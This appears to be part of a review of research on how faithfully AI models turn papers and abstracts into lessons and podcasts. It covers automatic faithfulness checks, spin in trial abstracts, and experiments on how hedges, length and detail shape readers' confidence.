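The longest outputs that researchers have checked are podcast scripts. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, collected 1,500 documents of two to 50 pages, 300 each from academic, legal, policy, financial and medical sources. Five models turned them into conversations between a host and an expert. GPT-4o then scored every turn from 1 (entirely unfaithful to the document) to 5 (faithful).

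GPT-4o's scripts had the highest average score, at 3.89. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another company, also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own, so the result probably isn't just a judge favouring its own work. Across the five kinds of document, averages ranged from 3.38 for academic papers to 4.05 for policy documents.

To test GPT-4o as a judge, ten people scored 328 turns from 30 of the documents. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.63, well above the best of the other automatic measures (0.43), but the people and GPT-4o still disagreed on many individual turns.

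A script can get a low score even if everything in it is true. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a NotebookLM podcast about *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The hosts correctly mention ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy, but ChatGPT didn't exist in 2017, so the paper can't support the statement and the method counts it as unfaithful. For a student, it may be the most useful sentence in the podcast, because it explains why people still read the paper. It could mislead only a listener who thought it came from the paper itself.

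The average of 3.38 therefore reflects both helpful background and fabrication, in unknown proportions. Dutta and colleagues suggest that scores vary between fields because of what models already know. Academic papers may also need more explanation than policy reports, which would lower their scores even if every explanation were correct. The scoring also covers the host's turns, and a host can lose marks for calling a topic important.

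The study is also limited as evidence about lessons made from abstracts. Its generators (GPT-4o, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3) were already old when it appeared in July 2026, and it used NotebookLM only for the example. The models also worked from whole documents. A model given only an abstract would have to add more to fill the same time, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

### Repairing or flagging unsupported passages

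Dutta and colleagues also tested a method they call catch-n-repair to reduce unfaithful turns. A small model checks each turn as soon as the main model writes it. Before the conversation continues, the main model rewrites any flagged turn using only facts stated in the document. This keeps later turns from building on unfaithful ones.

To train the checker, they deliberately had a larger model write scripts that strayed from their sources, which gave them about 17,600 faithful turns and 9,400 unfaithful ones. The checker was only moderately good at spotting unfaithful turns, with an F1 score of 67%. F1 falls both when the checker misses unfaithful turns and when it flags faithful ones.

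The gains were modest. GPT-4o's average rose from 4.2 to 4.4 on 20 new documents of the same five kinds, and from 4.0 to 4.4 on 20 documents of other kinds. Across all the models, scores improved by about 5% on the first set and 10% on the second. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain with so few documents, but every model improved and a second judge found the same pattern.

For teaching, the larger concern is that a checker that works perfectly would delete the definition of whiplash along with the remark about ChatGPT and any invented results. Dutta and colleagues measured how faithful the scripts were to the source and how much of it they covered, but not whether anyone learned more from the repaired scripts.

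*TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a system that writes exam questions from Bangladeshi science textbooks and scores how well the textbook supports each one. It flags unsupported items for a teacher to review instead of removing them automatically. Flagging suits elaboration better, because a teacher can keep a correct addition and reject a false one. But the review takes the teacher's time, and it only works if the teacher knows the subject well enough to tell the difference. A teacher who uses an AI-made lesson to cover unfamiliar research may not know the subject that well.

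### Lessons with references that don't exist

Only one of these checks looked at complete lessons. Lin, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons*, gave GPT-4o research articles on tutoring and had it write training lessons for new tutors of middle-school mathematics. Each lesson had learning objectives, two scenarios with questions, a section of instruction, and a conclusion with a list of references. The researchers produced 15 lessons by covering three topics and trying five ways of splitting the task, from writing the whole lesson at once to writing each section separately.

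Two experienced tutors rated the 15 lessons on 17 criteria. Only one lesson met the criterion for authentic references. The others cited works that don't exist, even though the model could have copied real references from the articles in the prompt. The study doesn't report what share of the references were false, so a lesson could have failed because of a single one. But a false reference does more harm than most errors of its size, because a careful student who tries to check the lesson won't find the source.

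The scenarios were also invented, which was not a problem. One features a tutor, Alex, and a student, Jamie, who waits for answers instead of attempting the problems. Nobody would mistake them for study participants. An invented example becomes a fabrication only when the lesson presents it as fact, for instance by describing a typical patient as if she had taken part in the trial.

Lessons written in three parts did better on most things, meeting an average of 14.7 criteria, compared with 10.7 for those written in one go. Dividing the work didn't solve the problem with references, though, and two professional lesson designers found other weaknesses in the three-part versions. The quiz feedback tended to explain why the correct answer was right but not why the others were wrong. One lesson mentioned a teaching method called the Science Writing Heuristic without saying what it was. The same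 lesson could therefore contain too much material in one place and too little explanation in another, and a rule to add less would make the lack of explanation worse.

Fifteen lessons on how to tutor, written by a 2024 model, are weak evidence about the lessons current models write on medical trials. No one seems to have repeated this kind of check with a current model that had only a research abstract as its source.

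### Asking for the paper and getting the abstract

A user can try to avoid these problems by pointing the model to the whole paper, but the model may not read it. *PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their ordinary websites. For each of 140 papers, the researchers gave the title and web address and asked for five simple things: the last sentence of the introduction, the number of figures, the number of tables, the caption of one figure and the caption of one table. Every paper was free to read online, so paywalls could not explain any failures.

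The chatbots got at least one item wrong for 73% to 91% of the papers. The most common error was returning text from the abstract instead of the introduction. Wu and colleagues think this happened because abstracts often appear in search results, while the rest of a paper takes further steps to open. Some of the wrong captions came from other web pages, such as a blog post that paraphrased the original.

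In one case, GPT-5 reported four tables in the conference version of *Attention Is All You Need*, which has three, and supplied a caption for the fourth. Wu and colleagues noticed that with famous papers like this one, models tended to give a fixed answer even when the document contradicted it. A lesson on a well-known trial could go wrong in the same way, by mixing the paper's content with what the model learned about it in training.

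In another test, closer to what a lesson requires, researchers gave each chatbot three papers, with a claim about each, and asked whether each paper supported its claim. At least one verdict was wrong in 12% to 18% of cases. The chatbots seemed to read the abstract first and open the rest only if the abstract didn't answer the question, so they missed points that came late in a paper. When the researchers supplied the full text through the companies' APIs, the failure rate fell to between 1% and 3%.

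The models themselves could do much better. On the five-item task, GPT-5 was right for 88% to 92% of papers when the researchers ran it as an agent that could search and open pages over several steps, compared with 39% to 51% for GPT-4o. These runs took three to five times as long and cost much more. Chatbots have changed since 2025, and their websites may now open papers more reliably, but uploading the PDF instead of a link is an easy way to avoid the risk. Asking for a detail that appears only in the methods section, such as how many patients dropped out, is a quick test of whether the model has read beyond the abstract.

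## Automatic checks: what faithfulness scores detect and miss

Checking a lesson by hand is slow. The two medical students who worked on *FACTPICO* went through 345 short summaries, and a ten-minute podcast script is about as long as twelve of them. Developers therefore use programs that compare a text with its source and return a score. Most of these programs measure faithfulness, so they treat the source as correct.

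### How a program checks a claim

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a claim faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim is unfaithful if it contradicts or misinterprets the document, or says something the document can't confirm. Programs make this judgement in several ways.

An entailment model estimates how likely it is that one sentence implies another. To check a lesson, a program runs the model on every pairing of a lesson sentence with an abstract sentence and combines the results into a score. In the invented breast-cancer lesson, "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B" would closely match the abstract's conclusion, while the sentence about 3% of women stopping treatment would match nothing. The method works less well when the support for a claim is spread across several sentences of the abstract.

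In a question-answering check, the program picks a phrase from the lesson, such as "400", and writes a question that the phrase answers ("How many women did the trial enrol?"). Another model then answers the question using only the abstract, and the program compares the two answers. The answers would match for "400", but the abstract doesn't say how many women stopped treatment, so the lesson's sentence about that would get a low score.

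Many programs also split the text into single claims, because one sentence can combine a true statement with a false one. Splitting shows where an error is, but it may not make the verdicts more accurate. When Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in their test data, the average scores of ten checkers changed by no more than half a point out of 100.

An LLM judge receives a source and a claim and labels the claim as supported or unsupported, often with reasons. Si and colleagues tested several judges on 12 collections of human-labelled claims. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, though GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 72.7 to 93.5 across collections. FaithLens, a much smaller model they trained for this task, averaged 86.4. It cost about 10 cents for 1,200 claims,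 compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

Even a good checker's flags are often wrong when errors are rare. Suppose a lesson makes 100 claims, ten of them unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims but also flags 10% of the supported ones. Nine of its 18 flags will be wrong. If only two claims are unsupported, about five out of six flags will be wrong. These rates are illustrative, but false alarms like these are why someone still has to review what the checker flags.

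### Scoring the breast-cancer lesson

The simplest faithfulness score is the fraction of claims that are supported. The breast-cancer lesson has six claims to check, because one of its five sentences makes two claims.

| Claim in the lesson | Does the abstract support it? | Value to a student |
|---|---|---|
| Endocrine treatments slow some breast cancers by blocking hormones | No | True and helpful |
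| The trial enrolled 400 women | Yes | True |
| Their cancer had worsened despite hormone treatment | Yes | True |
| Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B | Yes | Overstates the trial |
| Treatment A keeps advanced breast cancer in check for longer | No | Overstates it further |
| Only 3% of the women stopped because of side effects | No | Invented |

The score is 3/6, or 50%. If the program didn't split any sentences, it would be 2/5, or 40%. A more lenient program might also count the claim about keeping cancer in check as supported, because the abstract reports a longer median time to progression on A. That would raise the score to 4/6, or 67%. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless its publisher explains how the program divides the text and how strict it is.

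The bigger problem is that the spun conclusion raises the score as much as the number of patients does, while the explanation of hormones lowers it as much as the invented 3% does. Deleting the three unsupported claims would raise the score to 100%, but the lesson would still say that A was at least as effective as B, and a beginner would no longer learn what the treatments do.

The score also does not measure omissions. A lesson consisting only of "The trial enrolled 400 women" would score 100%, and so would one that left out a disappointing primary outcome, which is one of the most common forms of spin.

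A sentence that corrects the spin can lower a lesson's faithfulness score, because a program that compares sentences might classify it as contradicting the abstract's conclusion. An LLM judge that used the confidence interval could accept the correction.

### Checking explanations against outside sources

*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) was designed to avoid counting useful explanations as errors. The study began with 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review authors wrote the summaries themselves. Annotators with biomedical degrees sorted the summaries' 2,740 sentences into those that simplify the abstract and those that add explanation.

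They classified 1,213 sentences (44%) as explanations and found no matching passage in the abstract for 796 of those. The simple score for these summaries would therefore be about 71%, even though You and Guo assume that every sentence is correct. If a lesson had the same score, we couldn't tell from it whether the unsupported 29% of sentences were accurate explanations or inventions.

PlainQAFact uses a small model to decide whether each sentence is a simplification or an explanation. It checks simplifications against the abstract by question answering. For explanations, it also retrieves passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The final score is the average for each type of sentence, weighted by how many there are:

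score = (average for simplifications × their number + average for explanations × their number) ÷ total number of sentences

In the breast-cancer lesson, a textbook would probably support the sentence about hormones, which would raise the simple score from 50% to 67%. The overstated conclusion would still pass because it agrees with the abstract. Using outside evidence also creates a new risk that the program will treat the invented 3% as an explanation, find a similar figure from another trial, and accept it.

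To test the method, You and Guo had GPT-4o rewrite every sentence of the human-written summaries to make it false. They then measured each checker's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true summary higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%. QAFactEval is an older question-answering method that uses no outside sources.

| Test | PlainQAFact | QAFactEval | GPT-4o as judge |
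|---|---|---|---|
| PlainFact, the annotated summaries | 96.4% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| CELLS, other human-written summaries | 93.8% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| Explanations from PlainFact only | 83.3% | 79.3% | 88.7% |
| FareBio, summaries written by AI models | 66.1% | 81.6% | 75.7% |

Retrieval helps with explanations. In a separate comparison of evidence sources, the AUC rose from 72.7% with the abstract alone to 81.0% with both outside sources added. But PlainQAFact's lead over QAFactEval on explanations was not statistically significant (p = .056), and GPT-4o did better than both. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it was judging errors it wrote itself.

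FareBio is the most relevant test for lessons because AI models wrote its summaries, and PlainQAFact did worse on it than six of the seven other checkers. The result is imprecise because FareBio has only 33 non-factual summaries, and the 99% confidence interval runs from 49% to 82%. You and Guo also point out that FareBio's labels are incomplete, so some "factual" summaries may contain errors. Still, the high scores on the other tests come from distinguishing correct summaries from ones in which every sentence is wrong, which is easier than finding a single bad sentence in an otherwise good lesson.

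The program also made mistakes on correct sentences. In one case, it took the answer "pregnancy" from the summary but "cycle control" from the passage it searched, probably because it had put the sentence in the wrong category. People also find the categories hard to tell apart, and the annotators' kappa for that distinction was only 0.43.

In their abstract, You and Guo write that PlainQAFact "consistently outperforms" existing metrics "across all evaluation settings", but their own results contradict this. A lesson based on that abstract could repeat the claim and get a perfect faithfulness score.

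### Comparing a conclusion with the rest of the abstract

Other checks test for overstatement itself. Koechli and colleagues had models classify 250 cancer trials as successful or unsuccessful. They reasoned that a conclusion may contain spin if a model labels the trial successful after reading only the conclusion, but unsuccessful after reading the whole abstract.

Eight of the ten conclusions that misled the best model, o1, had features that many readers would consider questionable. Six omitted the primary outcome, one reported an improvement in it only for a subgroup, and one mixed it with better secondary outcomes without distinguishing them.

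The other two were false alarms. In a trial on childhood leukaemia, the conclusion correctly reported better survival with total body irradiation. Irradiation was the standard treatment used for comparison, but o1 apparently assumed it was the new one. The conclusion was clear enough for a doctor who knew the field, but a beginner could make the same mistake as o1.

o1's 92% accuracy with conclusions alone is a measure of how often it judged the trial's outcome correctly, not how often it detected spin. Koechli and colleagues had no human labels for spin, so they couldn't count how many cases the method missed. It was probably many. The ten flagged trials were about 10% of the 104 that missed their primary outcome, whereas human auditors usually find spin in more than half of such abstracts. A conclusion can make a treatment sound too good without convincing a model that the trial succeeded.

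Koechli and colleagues also examined ten randomly chosen trials that o1 had correctly classified as unsuccessful. One trial's conclusion reported the primary outcome only for a subgroup that did well. If one in ten of the remaining unsuccessful trials had a conclusion like this, the method would have missed about as many of these cases as it found, though ten trials are too few for a reliable estimate.

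This check needs only the abstract, so students without access to the paper can use it. It could work for lessons too. A teacher could ask a model whether the trial met its primary outcome, once with only the lesson and once with only the abstract. Different answers would be a reason to look more closely. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would miss any overstatement that runs throughout the abstract and is repeated in the lesson.

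### Comparing claims with the full paper

If authors leave an unfavourable result out of the abstract, a checker needs the rest of the paper to find it. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches the body of a paper for text, tables and figures relevant to a claim in its abstract or introduction. It then scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated) and gives a reason for the score.

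In one demonstration, the researchers reworded a claim from a paper on how a language model's internal representations of sentences move during training, keeping the evidence the same. A version that claimed to "formally prove" the movement scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof, while one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. Amplified claims in lessons often involve the same kind of rewording, so a score that responds to it could be useful.

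The wider results were more modest. James and colleagues used 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models supplied the reference scores, in some cases after reading peer reviewers' comments. The best version of the system reached 0.578 on a measure of agreement with those scores, where 1 is perfect, and its scores were off by 0.15 on average. That may be accurate enough to separate "formally prove" from "observations suggest", but not to rank claims with similar scores.

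The reference scores are also only ratings by other models. Two researchers checked 30 claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is encouraging, but 30 claims is a small sample for a dataset of this size.

Automatic checks can also fail to find the relevant evidence. The best search model's 20 highest-ranked passages contained, on average, 48% of it. The scoring test used evidence that the annotating models had already selected, so the full process may be less accurate than the test suggests. A well-supported claim could look overstated because the search missed a table.

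James and colleagues recommend using a high score to trigger human review. Their system would need testing on medical trials, and on claims from lessons instead of abstracts. Even if it worked on those, it couldn't help a student who has only the abstract.

### Prompts that raise the score

Developers also use automatic scores to choose prompts, which can lead them to favour the wrong qualities in a summary. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six open-weight models summarise eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology with seven prompts each, producing 336 summaries. They used similarity to the abstract as an indirect measure of hallucination, and nobody checked the summaries for errors.

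Repeating one or two sentences of the abstract at the end of the prompt made the summaries share more words with the abstract. The average across six similarity measures was 0.545 with a plain request to summarise. It rose to 0.632 when the prompt repeated two key sentences and to 0.680 when it repeated two random ones. Since random sentences raised the average more than key ones, the models may simply have copied more of the text.

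A more explicit instruction, "Write a concise abstract summarising this text", reduced similarity in meaning. The summaries weren't necessarily worse, because the word "concise" may have made them shorter, and some of the measures penalise a summary for leaving out words from the source.

Word overlap reveals little about accuracy. The corrected breast-cancer abstract concludes that A "was not more effective" than B. If a summary dropped the "not" from "Treatment A was not more effective than comparator B", it would reverse the meaning but keep eight of the nine words. Its overlap would be 89%, much higher than a careful paraphrase would score.

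The pilot shows that prompts affect how closely a summary follows an abstract, but not that repeating sentences prevents false statements. Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty directly, so their work is a better guide to prompting.

### What current grounding scores mean for lessons

Grounding benchmarks test how well models keep to a supplied document. In the original FACTS Grounding test from Google DeepMind (2024), a model used such a document to answer a request. Three LLM judges checked whether the response addressed the request and then whether the document supported the answer. The score was an average over 1,719 examples. Because the answer must address the request, a model can't get a high score with a single safe sentence, as it could with the simple score.

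In December, Google DeepMind (2025) published results for 15 models on a larger set of tests that included an updated version of FACTS Grounding. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, but its grounding score of 69.0% was below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%, so a newer model isn't always better at keeping to its source. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

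The test grades whole answers, and an answer can fail because of one unsupported statement or because it didn't do what the user asked. A score of 76% therefore doesn't mean that 24% of a model's claims are false.

Vectara, an AI company, runs a leaderboard that ranks models on their summaries of articles. A detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, so the ranking depends on the detector as well as the models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a newer leaderboard, built because existing detection methods had shortcomings. Its LLM judge receives examples of hallucinations that people have marked.

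These benchmarks are useful for choosing a model that is less likely to invent a dropout rate, but they are poor measures of spin and the quality of explanations, for the same reasons the simple score is. They also don't test whether a model can expand a short abstract into a long lesson without inventing things.

Experts can still find problems that an overall score would hide. In *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026), five astronomers rated 141 answers from a system that drew on 31 documents from their field. Answers to factual questions averaged 4.17 out of 5 for faithfulness, but those that required comparing models or datasets averaged 2.97. The system had to link its answers to passages it had retrieved, yet in one comparison it reported a 2.4-fold difference where the source supported 1.2-fold.

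The astronomers also found nearly correct answers. One answer identified the right trend but gave the wrong figure for the scatter in the data and left out important conditions. Boscoe and colleagues think benchmarks would probably miss such errors, though they didn't test this. For lessons, the missing conditions matter most, because a student who doesn't know a result depends on them has no reason to look for them. The study covered one research group and one open-weight model, and each astronomer rated different answers, so the averages are rough.

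## Reader experiments: overstatement, confidence and calibration

An overstated lesson does harm only if someone believes it. Few researchers have tested how spin affects readers. Chiu and colleagues found that only three of the 35 reports they reviewed did so. Nobody appears to have compared what people believe after studying AI-made lessons based on abstracts with spin and abstracts without it. The evidence therefore comes from experiments with other texts, including abstracts, news stories, single sentences and short AI answers.

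### Clinicians reading cancer abstracts

The 30 pairs of cancer abstracts that Yun and colleagues gave to language models came from SPIIN, a randomised trial published as *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). The researchers recruited 300 clinicians who had published trials, worked on them as investigators or reviewed French research grants. They randomly assigned each clinician to read one abstract, either an original with spin or a neutral rewrite. The clinicians didn't know what the researchers were testing.

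The clinicians then answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The group averages come from The ASCO Post's news report *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, which mistakenly states that the researchers rewrote abstracts to add spin.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | .030 |
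| How rigorous was the trial? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | .034 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | .029 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | .18 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | .061 |

Spin raised the average benefit rating given by clinicians who run trials by 0.71 points. The 95% confidence interval was 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to moderate. Clinicians who read spun abstracts gave the treatments an average of 3.6, well below the middle of the scale. On the same abstracts, the average gap for the language models was 3.38 points.

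Clinicians who read spun abstracts thought better of the treatment even though they rated the trials as less rigorous. (The published interval for the difference in rigour runs from −1.13 to 0.05, but the p-value implies that the upper limit should be −0.05.)

The last two differences in the table were not significant, although the one for running another trial was almost as large as the one for benefit.

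### Patients reading health news

Spin had a larger effect on patients. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues showed news stories about drug research to 900 members of Inspire, an online community for patients and their carers. Each trial covered a different type of research and used ten published stories that contained spin, plus a version of each rewritten without it. Each participant read one story and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

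| Research behind the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early human trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These effects are about two to three times as large as the one in SPIIN. Boutron and colleagues suggest three reasons: trial specialists have more practice in interpreting research, news stories contain more spin than abstracts, and abstracts give figures that help readers judge the result. A lesson for beginners has a similar audience to a news story, and a simple lesson may also leave out the figures.

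The trials probably overestimate the effect of ordinary spin. When several news stories about a study contained spin, the researchers chose the one with the most. They also added warnings to the neutral versions, so the differences reflect both the warnings and the removal of spin. The participants were also not typical of the public. Only 900 of the 80,763 people invited (1.1%) took part and read their story, and most were women over 50.

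Even the neutral stories did not make readers realistic about the treatments. The researchers' standard warning for laboratory and animal research stated that less than 1% of drugs tested this way are approved for patients, yet readers of the neutral versions still gave the treatments an average score of 5.8. They may not have treated the scale as a percentage, but 5.8 is high for a drug with such poor odds.

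The ratings also varied little with the strength of the evidence. Stories with spin averaged 7.5 when they described laboratory or animal research and 7.2 when they described later randomised trials. The stories covered different drugs, so the comparison isn't strict, but it gives no sign that readers trusted stronger evidence more.

An earlier study, *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, examined 41 trials. Of the 17 with spin in the abstract, 16 had the same spin in the press release and the news, compared with only three of the other 24 that had any spin in both. After reading the news coverage, the study's assessors overestimated the treatment's benefit for 10 of the 41 trials (24%). This study is the closest match to the path from abstract to AI lesson to reader, although people wrote all the texts and the assessors were the only readers.

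### Overconfidence and lost hedges

The spin experiments measured how much readers' opinions changed, but not how well calibrated the readers were. Measuring calibration would require knowing which claims are true.

Overstated lessons can make a reader too confident in a particular finding, such as the claim that treatment A is at least as effective as comparator B. They can also leave the reader unable to tell firm findings from tentative ones, because they remove the hedges that marked the difference.

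Suppose a student reads lessons on 100 research findings. In the original papers, researchers hedged 50 of the findings and stated the other 50 firmly. Later research supports 40% of the hedged findings and 80% of the firm ones. If every lesson sounds equally confident, the student may give each finding an 80% chance of holding up, which is right for the firm findings but 40 percentage points too high for the hedged ones.

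Two measures capture the different kinds of damage. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group claims by how confident the reader is in them, then average the gap between confidence and truth:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all claims × |average confidence − share that are true|)

The student's findings form a single group because the student is 80% confident in each one. Of these findings, 60% are true, so the calibration error is 20 percentage points. The other measure, AUC, is the chance that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen true finding than in a randomly chosen false one. Ties count as half, so a reader who is equally confident in every finding scores 50%.

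The table compares this student with two others, assuming that each acts on a finding, for example by changing their diet, only if it seems at least 70% likely to be true.

| Reader | Confidence in hedged half | Confidence in firm half | Calibration error | AUC | Findings acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the original hedges | 40% | 80% | 0 points | 71% | 50, of which 10 are wrong |
| Believes uniformly confident lessons | 80% | 80% | 20 points | 50% | 100, of which 40 are wrong |
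| Discounts all lessons equally | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 50% | None |

The reader who discounts every lesson equally is perfectly calibrated by this measure, because 60% of the findings hold up. But this reader no longer knows which findings to trust and misses 40 firm findings that were true. A lesson tool that added "may" to every sentence could have the same effect.

The percentages are invented, and the example assumes that authors hedge where the evidence is weak. If they hedge out of habit or state weak results firmly, as in spun abstracts, readers lose less when the hedges disappear, because those hedges were a poorer guide to the strength of the evidence.

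### How readers respond to hedges

Hedges can help only if readers notice them. *Generics in science communication* tested this with 192 laypeople, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Participants read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, each written as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). They used five-point scales to rate how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

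Averaged over all groups, including the models, hedged conclusions scored 0.30 points lower than generics for how broadly they applied and 0.14 points lower for credibility. Readers take hedges into account, but these shifts are small. Past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower for breadth but slightly higher for credibility (0.05 points), so a writer can limit a claim to the people studied without making it less believable.

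Laypeople read the generics more broadly than specialists did. Psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. The specialists also distinguished more sharply between a generic and the same claim in the past tense, while laypeople still read the past-tense versions as applying quite widely. This weakens the case for making models summarise research in the past tense, a remedy proposed earlier by Peters and Chin-Yee, who also co-wrote this study.

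The models gave the highest ratings. ChatGPT-5 rated the credibility of generics 1.05 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated it 0.69 points higher. When asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized result, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic, the least popular option. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. DeepSeek favoured "this study suggests", as the human participants did.

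The study is limited as a test of calibration because it didn't establish which of the 18 conclusions were true. A higher rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since some generics, such as the one about statins, have strong support. Readers also saw the sentences without context, whereas a lesson might explain who took part in the research it describes.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found evidence that AI rewriting can remove the differences between hedged and firm texts. They passed texts through chains of 100 steps. At each step, Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous version and wrote a message with the important parts for the next AI agent. Cautious texts became firmer and assertive ones became softer until they converged on moderate confidence, so readers of the final versions had fewer cues to tell which texts had originally been cautious.

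In a separate test, Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in a short invented news article about library renovations. Only about nine survived the full chain. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and supporting details quickly disappeared. Asking the model to write the last version for a human reader didn't restore them.

People who read the relayed texts rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. The poorer recall is partly unavoidable, since readers can't remember details the text has lost. The higher credibility is more worrying because the texts had lost much of the information readers would need to judge them. However, a student's lesson may go through only one or two rewrites, not 100. Most of the loss in the news article came within the first 20 steps, and the published averages don't show how much a lesson would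 lose in a single step.

### Length and detail as sources of confidence

A lesson is usually longer than its abstract, and length alone can make people more confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

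People who read the models' ordinary explanations were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 59% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, had an AUC of 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

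Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The extra text didn't help them judge which answers were correct. AUC was 54% for answers with long explanations and 57% for answers with no explanation. The data were about four times as likely if the true AUCs were equal as if they differed.

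People were much less confident in the model's answer when it wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am sure". The researchers then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

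This is good evidence that hedges help when they are in the right places, but it is hard to apply to lessons. The model's internal confidence concerned whether its answer was correct. A lesson needs to convey how strong a study's evidence is, and a model's confidence that an abstract contains a claim can be high without any good reason to think the claim is true. Tayebi Arasteh found that the grades models gave to medical evidence were no better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues also used old models, and a 100-word explanation is far shorter than a podcast.

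Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured changes in belief more directly. They asked 304 people how strongly they believed a series of factual claims and opinions, showed them an AI response to each, and asked again. Some responses had more facts, statistics and sources than others, and the tone ranged from unsure to very confident.

Detailed responses with moderate confidence changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them change sides. A writer who keeps some hedges may therefore lose little persuasive power. The effect of detail is less reassuring, because a model adds detail when it turns an abstract into a lesson, and some of that detail may be wrong.

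AI summaries can also influence people who didn't ask for one. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four publicly debated issues, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position. The experiment does not show whether their views became more or less accurate.

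### The case for plain text

Many readers learn little from an abstract because they can't understand it, and a plain version can help them a lot. The largest test of this is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read 31 difficult texts from six subject areas in their original form, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini models, or in both. Participants answered two five-option questions about each text.

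Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was largest for biomedical research articles, at 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6). It persisted when people couldn't look back at the text while answering. This is strong evidence that AI can help the public understand research, although the team worked at Google and was testing its own system, built with Google's models.

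Confidence also rose, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale (0.21 to 0.27). That rise may be justified, since people who understand a text better should be more confident in their answers. But confidence also increased significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, which are not among the four areas where the researchers highlighted gains in accuracy. The confidence scale used phrases such as "somewhat confident" instead of probabilities, so the results don't show whether calibration improved.

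The questions tested whether people understood the text, not whether they had good reasons to believe its claims. Someone who read a simplified version of the breast-cancer abstract could correctly answer that treatment A was "at least as effective" and still be misled. Guidroz and colleagues also used a specially developed system, refining its prompt over 824 rounds while a second model checked for lost nuance, added claims and distorted meaning. A chatbot that is simply asked for a lesson doesn't have this check.

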